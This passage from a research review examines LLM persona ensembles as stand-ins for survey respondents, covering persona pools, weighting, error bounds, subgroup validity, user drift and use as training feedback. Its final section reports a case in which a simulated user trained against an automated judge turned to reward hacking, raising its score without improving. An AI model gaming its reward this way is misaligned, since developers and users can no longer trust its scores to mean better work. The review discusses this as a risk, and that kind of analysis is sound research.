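The descriptions also became more cheerful. Words such as "love", "proud" and "community" were common in the life stories, and hardship was largely absent. A pool like this lacks people with bitter or difficult lives, even though Li and colleagues generated about a million personas.

This seems to contradict P2P, whose model-written personas beat a census pool, but that pool came from PERSONA, in which a language model had already filled in many details. P2P has not been tested against the bare census personas that did best in Li and colleagues' study. Li and colleagues also did not weight their personas to match human answers. Fitted weights can undo much of a leftward lean if the pool still contains enough conservative personas, so the skew is less serious for P2P than for an unweighted sample. The correction could still distort the answers to other questions, because it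 may put a lot of weight on a few of those personas.

Getting the basic demographics right is much easier. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* compared the million records in the Korean version of NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas with official statistics on sex, age and province. No group's share differed by more than 1.81 percentage points from the population register for April 2026, or by more than 0.56 points from the 2024 census of Korean nationals.

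Both comparisons used the same personas, and only the reference changed. Korea is ageing quickly, so people aged 70 and over made up 16.3% of adults on the April 2026 register but 15.2% of the personas. *Raking*, which adjusts the weights until each trait separately matches its official total, cut the discrepancy from 1.81 points to 0.73, with weights between 0.91 and 1.09. Directly weighting each combination of traits removed the discrepancy.

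Researchers should do this against up-to-date statistics, but the original discrepancy was under 2 points, which is small compared with P2P's typical error of 12 points.

### Attributes taken from published research

It may be better to choose attributes known to affect the answers. *MetaPersona* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to extract variables and the relationships between them from the titles and abstracts of 11,638 studies of human subjects. For a new task, the system finds the 20 most relevant studies and maps how demographic traits relate to psychological traits, and how psychological traits relate to the outcome. It then selects the three psychological traits with the most links. For a task on misinformation, these might include how carefully a person reflects before answering. Each persona gets real demographics and a value for each selected trait, drawn at random in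 line with the mapped relationships.

They tested three tasks: telling real headlines from fake ones, reporting attitudes to income redistribution, and reporting software developers' attitudes to AI tools. All the personas had the demographics of real respondents, so the comparison isolates the effect of the other details in their descriptions. The table gives the distance between the simulated and human distributions. Lower is better, and figures are comparable only within a task.

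| Task and model | Demographics only | Life story | Traits chosen by the model | MetaPersona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, GPT-5.2 | 0.248 | 0.303 | 0.257 | 0.118 |
| Headlines, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.153 | 0.172 | 0.151 | 0.065 |
| Headlines, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.225 | 0.199 | 0.257 | 0.045 |
| Redistribution, GPT-5.2 | 0.583 | 0.627 | 0.570 | 0.642 |
| Redistribution, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.416 | 0.444 | 0.360 | 0.524 |
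| Redistribution, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.630 | 0.371 | 0.774 | 0.364 |
| AI tools, GPT-5.2 | 0.808 | 0.863 | 0.871 | 0.616 |
| AI tools, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.931 | 0.900 | 0.736 | 0.763 |
| AI tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.477 | 0.773 | 0.605 | 0.466 |

Adding a life story made the match worse in six of the nine cases. This result, from newer models, partly supports Li and colleagues. MetaPersona did better than demographics alone in seven cases. It helped most clearly on headlines, where personas with only demographics did the task too well. With GPT-5.2, those personas scored 25 points too high on a 100-point scale, and MetaPersona roughly halved that error. On redistribution, however, MetaPersona was the worst of the four methods with two of the three models.

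MetaPersona also depends on a language model more than its label "empirically grounded" suggests. Abstracts rarely report how a trait is distributed, and most give only the direction of a relationship, so GPT-5.2 supplied the shape of each distribution and the strength of a relationship when the abstract omitted it. The published studies therefore mainly determine which traits go into the description and whether they raise or lower the outcome.

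The traits are also chosen for one task, whereas a persona ensemble has to answer the calibration questions as well as the target question. Traits chosen for a question about fake headlines may not affect answers to calibration questions about pensions, and researchers can fit the weights only to differences between personas that show up in the calibration answers. A researcher using this approach in an ensemble would need calibration questions that the same traits affect.

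## How can the uncertainty of a prediction be measured?

Suppose a researcher has chosen a pool of personas, fitted the weights and predicted that 65% of the public will support a proposal. The fit on the calibration questions gives little idea of how far off that figure might be. Economists have the same problem with synthetic control, and several of their solutions apply to personas if questions take the place of years.

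### Why an ordinary standard error is not enough

A standard error shows how much an estimate would change if a researcher drew a new sample. If California's sales figures count every pack sold, they contain no sampling error, but synthetic California could still be a poor estimate of what sales would have been without the law.

The textbook chapter *Synthetic Control* discusses a study of Miami by the economist David Card. About 125,000 people left Cuba in 1980, and most settled in Miami. Card compared the city with Atlanta, Houston, Los Angeles and Tampa. The chapter points out that his standard errors allowed for the limited number of workers in the data, but not for the chance that those four cities were the wrong comparison.

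Abadie and colleagues dealt with this by also applying synthetic control to states that had no such law. This is a placebo test, and for California it works as follows:

1. Pretend that one of the 38 donor states passed the law, and build a synthetic version of it from the other states, including California.
2. Measure the typical gap between the real and the synthetic state before the law and after it.
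3. Divide the later gap by the earlier one, so that a state with a poor fit from the start doesn't look like a state with a large effect.
4. Repeat this for every donor and rank all 39 ratios.

California had the largest ratio of the 39 states. If the law had no effect and every state was equally likely to rank first, the probability of this was 1 in 39, or 0.026. The assumption that every state was equally likely to rank first would hold if a lottery had decided which state got the law, but California's voters chose it.

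Spruk simulated what happens when the treated unit is unlike its donors. Intervals based on placebo errors should have contained the true effect 95% of the time. They contained it 93% of the time when the treated unit grew much as its 14 donors did, but 31% of the time when it grew more slowly than all of them.

For personas, comparing errors across questions is more useful than predicting each persona's answers from those of the others. It resembles the methods that compare errors across years. Predicting each persona from the others would be the direct equivalent, but it would reveal little about people, because personas from one model can reproduce each other's answers almost perfectly.

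### Comparing a state with its own past

*An Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Method for Counterfactual and Synthetic Controls* (Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu, 2017) tests one possible effect at a time. Suppose sales were 80 packs per person in the first year after the law, and the researcher is testing whether the law could have cut them by 10. Adding the 10 back gives 90 packs, which is what sales would have been without the law if the guess is right. The researcher then fits the weights to all the years, including this adjusted one, and calculates the gap between real and synthetic sales in each.

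If the guess is right, the last gap should look like the others. With 19 years before the law and one after, the last gap has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest. The researcher rejects any guess that makes the last gap unusually large, and the remaining guesses form the interval.

The main assumptions are that the errors behave the same way after the law as before it, and that errors far apart in time are nearly unrelated. If the gaps are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the guarantee is exact for any number of years, however badly the weights overfit.

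For the test to be exact, the weights must also be fitted to the adjusted year. Fitting them only to the earlier years makes the gaps in those years artificially small, so the gap in the adjusted year looks large by comparison. In a simulation with 19 earlier years and 50 donors, Chernozhukov and colleagues found that leaving the adjusted year out of the fit moved the rate of false rejections well away from the intended 10%.

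A gap that drifts over time violates the assumption. When Spruk applied the method to California, the interval for the law's effect ran from −99 to 91 packs. For West Germany, the interval was empty because the test rejected every possible effect of reunification.

Cattaneo, Feng and Titiunik (2019), in *Prediction Intervals for Synthetic Control Methods*, separate two sources of error. The first is the weights, which depend on noise in the data from the years before the law. They simulate how the weights could vary and work out how far this could move the prediction. The second is noise in the treated unit's outcome after the law, which would remain even with the best possible weights. Nobody can observe that noise separately from the law's effect, so they model it under several assumptions and check how much the prediction interval depends on them.

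This method did best among the existing ones in Spruk's simulations. Its nominal 95% intervals covered the true effect at least 99% of the time in the two basic designs, but only 85% when each year's noise carried over strongly into the next. For California, it gave a range of −16.6 to 3.4 packs per year for the average effect, which includes zero.

### Honest inference with an imperfect fit

Spruk's own method starts from the fact that the years before the law are usually used both to set the weights and to estimate how large the errors are. In California, predictions from weights fitted to 1970–1979 were typically off by 0.34 packs in those years, after allowing for a constant difference in level. In 1980–1988 they were off by 2.5 packs. The errors in the fitting years therefore understated the later errors about sevenfold.

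Spruk splits the years before the law into two blocks and uses the first to set the weights. The second shows how the gap between the real and the synthetic state is changing and how noisy it is. Spruk fits a line to this gap and extends it into the years after the law. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual gap in those years and the line.

Without the law, the gap might have bent away from the line anyway. Spruk therefore assumes a limit *C* on how fast its slope could change, but leaves the slope itself free. The interval is

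estimated effect ± (largest bias possible under *C* + *t* × standard error)

where *t* comes from Student's distribution, which allows for having only a few years from which to judge the noise. The interval contains the true average effect at least 95% of the time, even in a short data set and with any fitting rule that uses only the first block. This guarantee requires *C* to be large enough and the noise to be normally distributed, independent from year to year, and equally variable before and after the law.

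The right value of *C* can't be determined from the data, so Spruk reports the smallest value at which the interval includes zero. For California, the estimate with *C* = 0 is −8.1 packs, with an interval from −15.1 to −1.0. The interval includes zero once the slope can change by 0.017 packs per year each year, and the slopes of the placebo gaps changed by more than that in 34 of the 38 donor states. Spruk used only the sales data, without the other characteristics in the original study, but the result makes the evidence for Proposition 99 look much weaker than a probability of 0.026 suggests. The estimated effect of German reunification was more robust. None of the 16 donor countries had a placebo gap whose slope changed enough to make the interval include zero, although one did when Spruk stopped treating 1990 as a normal year.

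The curvature limit depends on time order, so it has no direct equivalent for personas. But a researcher can still separate the questions used for fitting from those used to measure error, and ask how much worse the errors would have to be to change the conclusion.

### An error bound from held-out questions

For a persona ensemble, the simplest approach is to leave out each calibration question in turn, refit the weights to the rest, predict the omitted question and record the size of the error. With 19 calibration questions, this gives 19 errors. If the target question is exchangeable with them, its error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 20 errors, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the 18th smallest of the 19 known errors. That 18th smallest error is therefore a 90% bound.

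With *n* errors, the 90% bound is the *k*th smallest error, where *k* is 0.9(*n* + 1) rounded up. With nine errors, the bound is the largest one. With eight, *k* is still nine, so the errors give no finite 90% bound, and the only limit at that level is that a share can't be wrong by more than 100 percentage points. P2P had about 110 calibration questions from the trust-in-science survey, so its bound would be the 100th smallest error.

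The 90% is an average over calibration sets and targets, so the bound doesn't necessarily have a 90% chance of holding for a particular question that looks hard to predict.

Exchangeability is plausible if the researcher picked the target at random from the same survey, but it fails when the target is on a new topic. A bound computed from questions about religion is not guaranteed to hold for questions about politics, no matter how many religion questions were used. Wang and colleagues found larger errors on questions about politics.

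A researcher who expects to face new topics could instead hold out whole topics and record the error on one randomly chosen question from each. The sample size is then the number of topics. One study described below uses a version of the World Values Survey with 12 subject categories, so the 90% bound would be the largest of the 12 errors. The method still relies on the new topic being no more unusual than the old ones.

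When exchangeability is doubtful, the bound can still help show how fragile a conclusion is. Suppose the ensemble predicts 65% support and the bound is 12 points. The conclusion that a majority supports the proposal holds if the error on the new topic is below 15 points, which is 25% more than the bound. If the prediction were 80%, the conclusion would hold for any error below 30 points, or two and a half times the bound. Asking some people the target question, as in prediction-powered inference, avoids the problem.

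### What refitting does to the guarantee

The 90% guarantee for held-out questions is only approximate because the errors come from different fits. With 19 calibration questions, each held-out error comes from weights fitted to 18 questions, while the target's error comes from weights fitted to all 19. This hardly matters if adding or removing one question barely changes the weights, but it can matter a lot if the weights are unstable, for instance when there are about as many personas as questions and the fit has no penalty.

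Two changes restore the exact guarantee under exchangeability. The simpler is to fit the weights once on half the questions and measure the errors on the other half. All the errors, including the target's, then come from the same weights. This leaves fewer questions for fitting the weights and for computing the bound.

The alternative follows Chernozhukov and colleagues. For a yes-or-no question, the researcher tries every possible answer from 0% to 100% yes, each time adding the target to the calibration set with that answer and refitting the weights. If the target's error is then among the largest 10%, the researcher rules out that answer. The remaining answers form the range. This method uses all the questions both to fit the weights and to measure the errors, but it requires about a hundred refits, which take little computation when only the weights change.

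Refitting must also repeat any earlier step that used the held-out question. P2P generates its personas from the wording of the training questions, so a question removed only from the regression still influences the pool. At 80 cents and 26 minutes per run, generating a new pool for each of 110 questions would cost about $90 and take two days. Holding out a tenth of the questions at a time would need only ten runs, but the errors within each tenth would then come from the same pool and weights. The researcher should also choose the penalty again without the held-out questions.

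### Five sources of uncertainty

A held-out error combines several kinds of error, and a researcher who wants to reduce it needs to know which of them is large.

| Source | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Human sampling error: the survey reached only some of the population | Resample the survey's respondents, or use its published margins of error |
| Random model answers | Ask the same personas the same questions again |
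| Random persona generation | Generate a new pool by the same procedure |
| Estimated weights | Refit the weights to resampled sets of calibration questions |
| Transfer to a new question | Predict questions that differ from the calibration questions as much as the target does |

Human sampling error is usually the smallest concern. With 1,000 respondents split evenly between yes and no, the typical error in the share answering yes is 1.6 percentage points. P2P is typically off by about 12 points, and removing the sampling error would reduce that only to about 11.9, because the squares of independent errors add.

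Wang and colleagues ran their main test of P2P three times. Each run generates new personas and new answers, so the spread between runs shows how much chance in those two steps affects the result. It doesn't measure how well the method transfers to a new question, because a fault that every persona shares will be present in every run. For example, three runs could predict 64%, 65% and 66% when the truth is 50%.

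P2P's error on test questions includes error from transfer to new questions, but only questions from the same survey. It is also an average, so it can be low even if a few errors are very large.

### How errors vary between questions

*Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (Lin, Wang and Iyengar, 2025) estimates the whole distribution of a simulator's errors across questions. The quantile curve shows, for example, the size of error that the simulator stays below on 50% or 90% of questions.

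Researchers have only a sample of people for each question, sometimes a small one, so they can't calculate the exact error of each prediction. Lin and colleagues therefore work out a range that probably contains the true human answer, and take the largest error that any answer in that range would imply. They sort these worst-case errors to draw the curve.

Some of the ranges will miss the true answer, so some of the worst-case errors will be too small. To compensate, the researcher reads the curve at a slightly higher point. If the ranges contain the truth with average probability γ, the bound for a share τ of questions is the worst-case error at the point

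γτ + (1 − γ)

They tested the method on 235 questions from the World Values Survey, with about 450 to 500 human answers and 200 simulated answers for each. They put the answers to each question on a scale from −1 to 1 and measured the squared difference between the human and simulated averages. Here γ was about 0.87, so the 90% bound is the 91.3% point of the curve, which is the 215th smallest of the 235 worst-case errors.

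This adjustment is exact only with a very large number of questions. With 235 questions, the strict guarantee requires reading the curve even higher. A nominal 90% bound is then guaranteed, with 95% confidence, to cover only about 79.5% of new questions. A bound from a few dozen questions would guarantee much less.

GPT-4o had the most stable errors of the four models tested, followed closely by GPT-5 mini. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B made larger errors on their worst questions. All four beat random answering on more than 80% of the questions but did badly on the hardest ones, which an average would have partly hidden. A simple method with no simulated respondents also did well over most of the curve. It predicted the answers to each question from human answers to questions with similar meanings, so a persona ensemble fitted to human answers should have to beat it too.

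The survey has more than 90,000 respondents, so the researchers could compare their bounds with something close to the truth. The bounds were much too wide with 50 human answers per question, but reasonably tight with 500 or more.

The personas in this study had no fitted weights, but the method works for any simulator, so it would also work for a weighted ensemble whose weights were fitted on separate questions. It assumes that the old and new questions are random draws from the same source, and Lin and colleagues list a shift to questions from a different source among the cases it doesn't yet cover.

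### How many people is a model worth?

A firm that simulates 10,000 respondents can calculate a margin of error of one percentage point. This margin covers only the randomness in the model's answers. If 60% of the simulated respondents answer yes but only 40% of real people do, simulating more respondents will shrink the margin without correcting the 20-point error.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, measure the quality of simulated answers by how many can be used before the confidence intervals become too narrow. They calculate an interval from the first few simulated answers to each calibration question, then recalculate it as they add more. The intervals shrink, and eventually too many of them miss the human result. For a new question, they use the largest number of answers reached before this happens.

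For 95% intervals, the procedure stops when more than 2.5% of the intervals miss the surveyed human result. This threshold is half the usual 5% because the survey also has errors. When an interval misses the true value, survey error moves the result further from the interval only about half the time. Otherwise it moves the result toward the interval and possibly inside it, so nearly half of the real misses could go undetected.

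They also widen the intervals by a fixed factor, since a biased model might otherwise fail at every sample size, and then adjust the chosen sample size to account for the widening. The result is called an effective human sample size. If it is 58, the model is about as informative as a machine containing 58 randomly chosen people, one of whom answers each time. Asking the machine 10,000 questions would reveal those 58 people's views very precisely, but not anyone else's.

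Huang and colleagues tested eight models on 385 opinion questions from the Pew panel. GPT-4o did best, with an effective sample of about 58 people. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models had to predict how many students would answer correctly, every model had an effective sample of about 20 people or fewer. All of these models are now old, and their personas had no fitted weights.

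The figure of 58 is approximate because the proof that the method recovers the number of hidden people applies to yes-or-no questions, while the opinion test used average scores on five-option questions. The figure also isn't directly comparable with the 17 respondents who would match P2P's typical error, because it depends on the intervals holding for about 95% of questions, not just a typical one.

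As with the other methods, the new question must come from the same source as the calibration questions. The formal guarantee also weakens when there are few calibration questions. With the 231 in the opinion test, a nominal 95% interval is guaranteed to cover the truth only about 86% of the time. In practice, the intervals missed about as often as intended, or less often.

The same calculation could measure how much weighting improves the predictions. A researcher could fit weights on one set of questions, then compare the effective sample size on another set with and without the weights. An increase from 20 people to 60 would be useful, but achieving it might still cost more than interviewing 60 people.

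### Trying many versions

All these guarantees assume that the researcher chose the method without looking at the results. Spruk cites work by Ferman, Pinto and Possebom showing that researchers using synthetic control can get the results they want by choosing among predictors and specifications. In Spruk's reanalysis of California, extending the first block of years from 1979 to 1982 alone changed the interval from [−15.1, −1.0] packs to [−14.2, 14.0].

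A persona ensemble involves even more choices, including the language model, the prompt, the pool, the penalty and the calibration questions. Trying several versions and reporting the one with the lowest held-out error makes the method look better than it is, because part of that version's lead is luck. For example, in the test of P2P's pool sizes, reporting only the best of the seven larger pools would reduce the typical miss from 10 points to 9, but there would be no reason to expect a better prediction next time.

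Choosing a version after seeing its prediction for the target is worse. Suppose a campaign group tries every combination of five models, four prompts and three penalties, which gives 60 predictions. If these vary independently around 47% support with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest will typically be nearly 59%. The group could publish that figure with a respectable held-out error, and readers could not tell from the error how the group had chosen it.

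The simplest protection is to fix every choice, including the rule for the error bound, before generating predictions for the target. A researcher who wants to compare versions can do so on one set of questions and measure the chosen version's error on a separate set. The researcher can also widen the interval to account for the search. Spruk does this for a limited family of ways to extend the gap past the law, and in the simulations the allowance for noise grew by about a quarter. This works only if the researcher states the whole family in advance, so it doesn't cover a prompt that someone rewrote after seeing an unwelcome prediction.

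## Can the ensemble be used for subgroups, experiments and training feedback?

All these error bounds concern a whole population's answer to an ordinary survey question. But the personas in an ensemble have ages, jobs and opinions, so a researcher may also want to study only the older ones, show them all an advertisement, or train a chatbot to give replies the personas like. Matching population averages does not by itself justify any of these uses.

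### Subgroups

Wang and colleagues prove that if a population's answers can be matched person by person, more than one ensemble will give the same totals. They show this by replacing one persona with a mixture of others. Suppose persona A has 10% of the weight and says yes half the time to each of two questions. Persona B always says yes to the first and no to the second, and persona C does the reverse. Moving all of A's weight to B and C, 5% each, leaves both totals unchanged.

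As written, the proof relies on there being someone whose answers are an average of other people's, so it doesn't cover people who give one definite answer to every question. The conclusion still holds for them if the public is split on at least two questions. For example, if half the public says yes to both and half says no to both, the totals are the same as if half said yes only to the first and half said yes only to the second.

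A persona's weight is therefore not an estimate of how many such people there are, although P2P's regression recovered even small weights when the population consisted of the model's own personas.

The smaller a group is, the less we can infer about it from a population total. Suppose 50% of the public supports a policy and a minority makes up 10% of the public. Support within the minority could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, while support among everyone else would range only from about 56% to 44%. An ensemble that overstated the minority's support by 40 points but was right about everyone else would be only 4 points off on the total, well within P2P's typical error of 12 points.

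Tests of language models as judges show how pooling can hide such errors. *AltRA-Test* (2026) checks whether a model can replace a human annotator, using chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety. Four models passed when the comparison pooled all annotators. Only one of them passed in all 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race, and the other three failed in the Latinx group. They failed narrowly, and passing 13 tests is harder than passing one, so this is modest evidence of a problem with that group.

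Telling a model which group to represent doesn't reliably help. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open models with human annotators who had rated how intimate, offensive or polite texts were. For models with instruction tuning (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), adding a demographic profile made almost no difference on average, because gains for some groups, such as White annotators and men, were offset by losses for others, such as Black and Asian annotators and women.

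The losses were largest for offensiveness. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 100, how far each group's average rating was from the average for all annotators, and how much the profile changed the instruction-tuned models' ratings.

| Profile | Real difference | Shift in the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| White | −1.8 | −2.6 |
| Black | +5.2 | +8.0 |
| Asian | −0.3 | +1.0 |
| Man | +0.6 | −0.4 |
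| Woman | +0.3 | +3.9 |

Women rated the texts almost exactly as annotators did overall, but the models overestimated how offensive women found them. Adding a Black profile moved the models' ratings in the right direction, but so far that they ended up further from Black annotators' ratings than with no profile. The loss of similarity was equivalent to moving about 30% of the responses one step on the five-point scale.

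Profiles helped every group in models without instruction tuning, although those models started out further from the human ratings. Larger models were no better at using the profiles. The study covers judgements of texts, not political opinions, and its models had at most 70 billion parameters. It is still a good reason not to infer a minority's views from the personas labelled as belonging to it.

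A researcher who wants results for a subgroup should fit and test the ensemble on that group's own answers. This takes more human data. In a survey of 1,000 people, a group that makes up 10% of the public has about 100 respondents, so sampling error alone is typically 5 percentage points on an evenly split question, about three times the error for the whole sample.

### When the treatment changes the person

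Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that a model may simulate different people when a researcher shows the same persona two versions of a message, so the experiment may be less controlled than it seems. A prompt such as "a 30-year-old man" leaves most of the person unspecified, and the model fills in the rest from context, including the message itself. For example, the model may simulate a serious athlete if a health coach discusses exercise in technical terms, but a less active man if the coach speaks generally.

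Suppose 80% of athletes and 50% of less active men would be satisfied with either coach. If the model simulates an athlete 80% of the time with the technical coach and 20% of the time with the other, satisfaction will be 74% for the technical coach and 56% for the other. The technical coach will appear to be 18 points better, although both coaches would satisfy the same men equally well.

In a real experiment, random assignment makes the two groups alike on average before the treatment, and the treatment can't change who the participants were. A language model has learned from text in which different kinds of people encounter different things, so the treatment is also a clue about the person. The result is selection bias:

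observed effect = true effect + difference due to simulating different people

Lin, Yun and colleagues call the change in the simulated people *user drift*. To detect it, they use *negative control outcomes*, which are traits that the treatment can't affect. An advertisement can't change someone's race, so if the simulated people report different races depending on which advertisement they saw, the model is simulating different people for each advertisement.

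The six models tested included Gemma-4-31B and Gemini 3 Flash. Each persona specified only an age and a sex. In a survey experiment, the personas read a statement for or against making border security a priority, then said how important it was to reduce illegal immigration. In two other experiments, the personas discussed a book or film with a chatbot that praised or criticised it. The negative controls included race, citizenship and party.

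These traits differed substantially between conditions for most models. In the film experiment, the two exceptions were GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B, the smallest and oldest models. The paper's explanation is that better models infer more about a person from context, so they may drift more.

The drift measurements need some caution because chance alone puts them above zero. The study measures each persona's drift as the share of answers that would have to change for the two conditions to match. With 30 runs per condition, as most models had, an evenly split yes-or-no trait would differ by about 10 points by chance, and with the five runs used for Gemini 3 Flash, by about 25. Some of the controls were also doubtful. In the survey experiment, they included the priority people give to fighting terrorism, which a statement about national security could really change.

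The proposed remedy is to fill in the missing traits. After the treatment, the researcher asks the simulated person about another trait, such as religion, randomly picks an answer from either condition, and adds it to the persona in both. The experiment then starts again with the fuller persona. In the survey experiment, adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased drift for several models, while adding religion and answers to questions closely related to the topic reduced it. The estimated effects changed over the first few rounds and then settled for most models, but there were no human results to check the final values against.

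Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that two runs starting with the same few traits can simulate different people, because those traits fit many possible people. They recommend adding any new trait to the prompt before asking further questions, or using a long life story from the start. But Li and colleagues found that long life stories written by a model moved its personas to the left.

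User drift is especially a problem for a fitted ensemble because each weight was chosen based on how the persona answered the calibration questions. If a treatment causes the model to simulate a different person in place of a persona with 5% of the weight, that different person's answers get the 5%. Drift may also be one reason models so often showed effects where people had shown none in the replication by Cui and colleagues.

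### Carrying weights from one condition to another

Econometricians have studied when weights learned under one condition can be used under another. Ordinary synthetic control doesn't need this, because its weights and its prediction both concern outcomes without the policy. The method in *Synthetic Interventions*, by Agarwal, Shah and Shen, predicts what would happen to a unit under a policy it never had. It first finds weights that reproduce the unit's outcomes when nobody has the policy:

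Yₙ(no policy) ≈ Σⱼ wⱼYⱼ(no policy)

The donors *j* are units that later get the policy. The same weights then give the prediction:

Yₙ(policy) ≈ Σⱼ wⱼYⱼ(policy)

The researchers tested this with data from an online company that had tried discounts of 10%, 30% and 50% on 25 groups of customers, each with about 10,000 people. For each group, they gave the method the engagement without a discount and under one of the three discounts, and it predicted the engagement under the other two. For each discount, the method's typical squared error was at least 98% lower than the error from averaging the results it was given for that discount.

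For this to work, a unit's underlying traits must be the same with and without the policy, though the policy may change how much each trait affects the outcome. A weighted combination of the donors' traits must also match the target's traits. Any trait that affects how the donors respond to the policy must also affect their outcomes without it, which might not be true of sensitivity to price.

A statistical test can check part of this by comparing the patterns of variation among donors before and after the policy, but passing it does not guarantee a large improvement over a simple average. In a second study, of COVID-19 deaths in 27 countries, the data passed the test for all three levels of restriction on movement, but the typical improvement was 80% for moderate restrictions, 46% for low ones and only 8% for severe ones.

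User drift violates the first condition because the treatment changes the persona's traits. *Causal Inference Using Factor Models* (2026) allows a unit's traits to differ with and without the treatment, but then weights learned from untreated outcomes may not fit treated ones.

The donors in the discount study were real customers who had received a discount, whereas a persona's reaction to a treatment is only the model's prediction. Even an ensemble that matched the public perfectly before the treatment, with no drift, could predict the wrong effect if the treatment changed the personas' responses more than it changed people's. To rule this out, a researcher needs results from people who received the same treatment or similar ones.

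### Training feedback

Developers often train a chatbot using a reward model, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer. A persona ensemble could do the same job by voting on pairs of replies. This is appealing because the votes would reflect a range of views in known proportions, which is close to what pluralistic alignment aims for.

However, training changes the replies that the ensemble scores. It makes high-scoring replies more common, and a reply can score highly either because people would like it or because the ensemble overestimates how many would. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 replies to a request. The share of people who would approve of each reply averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the ensemble's errors have a standard deviation of 12 points. If both are normally distributed and independent, the reply with the highest score will typically have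 a predicted approval of about 83% and a real approval of about 55%.

Repeated training could do more damage than picking the best of 100 replies, because it can shift the chatbot towards whole kinds of reply that the ensemble overrates. A low held-out error gives little protection against this, because training favours the replies that the ensemble overrates most. Using many personas would not correct the errors they share. For example, a chatbot trained to avoid offending the personas in Occhipinti and colleagues' study would learn an exaggerated idea of what women find offensive.

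We found no test of a survey-fitted ensemble as a source of training feedback, so the evidence comes from related systems. Kang and colleagues cite work in which training a simulated user to score well with an automated judge led to reward hacking, where a model raises its score without getting better at the task. The trained simulator assigned a lower probability to what real people had written. This suggests that using an imperfect judge as a training target is risky, though the judge in that work was not a weighted group of personas.

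Researchers have also proposed using groups of personas as judges. *Beyond a Single Judge* (2026) describes a panel of personas that evaluates AI-generated interfaces. Each persona bases its rating on documented evidence, and the personas influence one another's opinions.

Some model judges agree closely with people. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct preferred the same reply as human raters in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. But both the model and the raters were applying written criteria for what a particular user wanted. An ensemble would have to work out what the public wants without such criteria.

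Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, combine persona ratings with human ratings to estimate how people would rate a system's replies. In their simulations, confidence intervals based on persona ratings alone failed to cover the true human average reliably. Their method is related to prediction-powered inference, but it allows for differences between the replies that people rated and the ones the researcher wants to know about. The estimate is

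average of μ̂ over the new replies + average of α̂ × (Y − μ̂) over the human-rated replies

Here Y is a human rating and μ̂ is a prediction of Y that uses the persona ratings. A rated reply gets a large weight α̂ if replies like it are more common among the new replies than among the rated ones.

Suppose 80% of the rated replies are short and 20% are long, while a newly trained chatbot gives 20% short replies and 80% long ones. The predictions overstate approval by 5 points for short replies and by 20 for long ones. The unweighted correction would be 8 points. Weighting the rated replies to match the new chatbot's mix of lengths raises it to 17, the actual average error on the new replies.

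The estimate is valid if either the predictions or the weights are good enough. It also assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same kind of reply the same way in both settings. Guerdan and colleagues controlled the quality of the persona ratings in their simulations, so their results show that the correction can work but don't measure how good real personas are. Weighting cannot help with a kind of reply that nobody has rated, so developers who train on an ensemble's votes would need to keep collecting human ratings as the chatbot's replies change.
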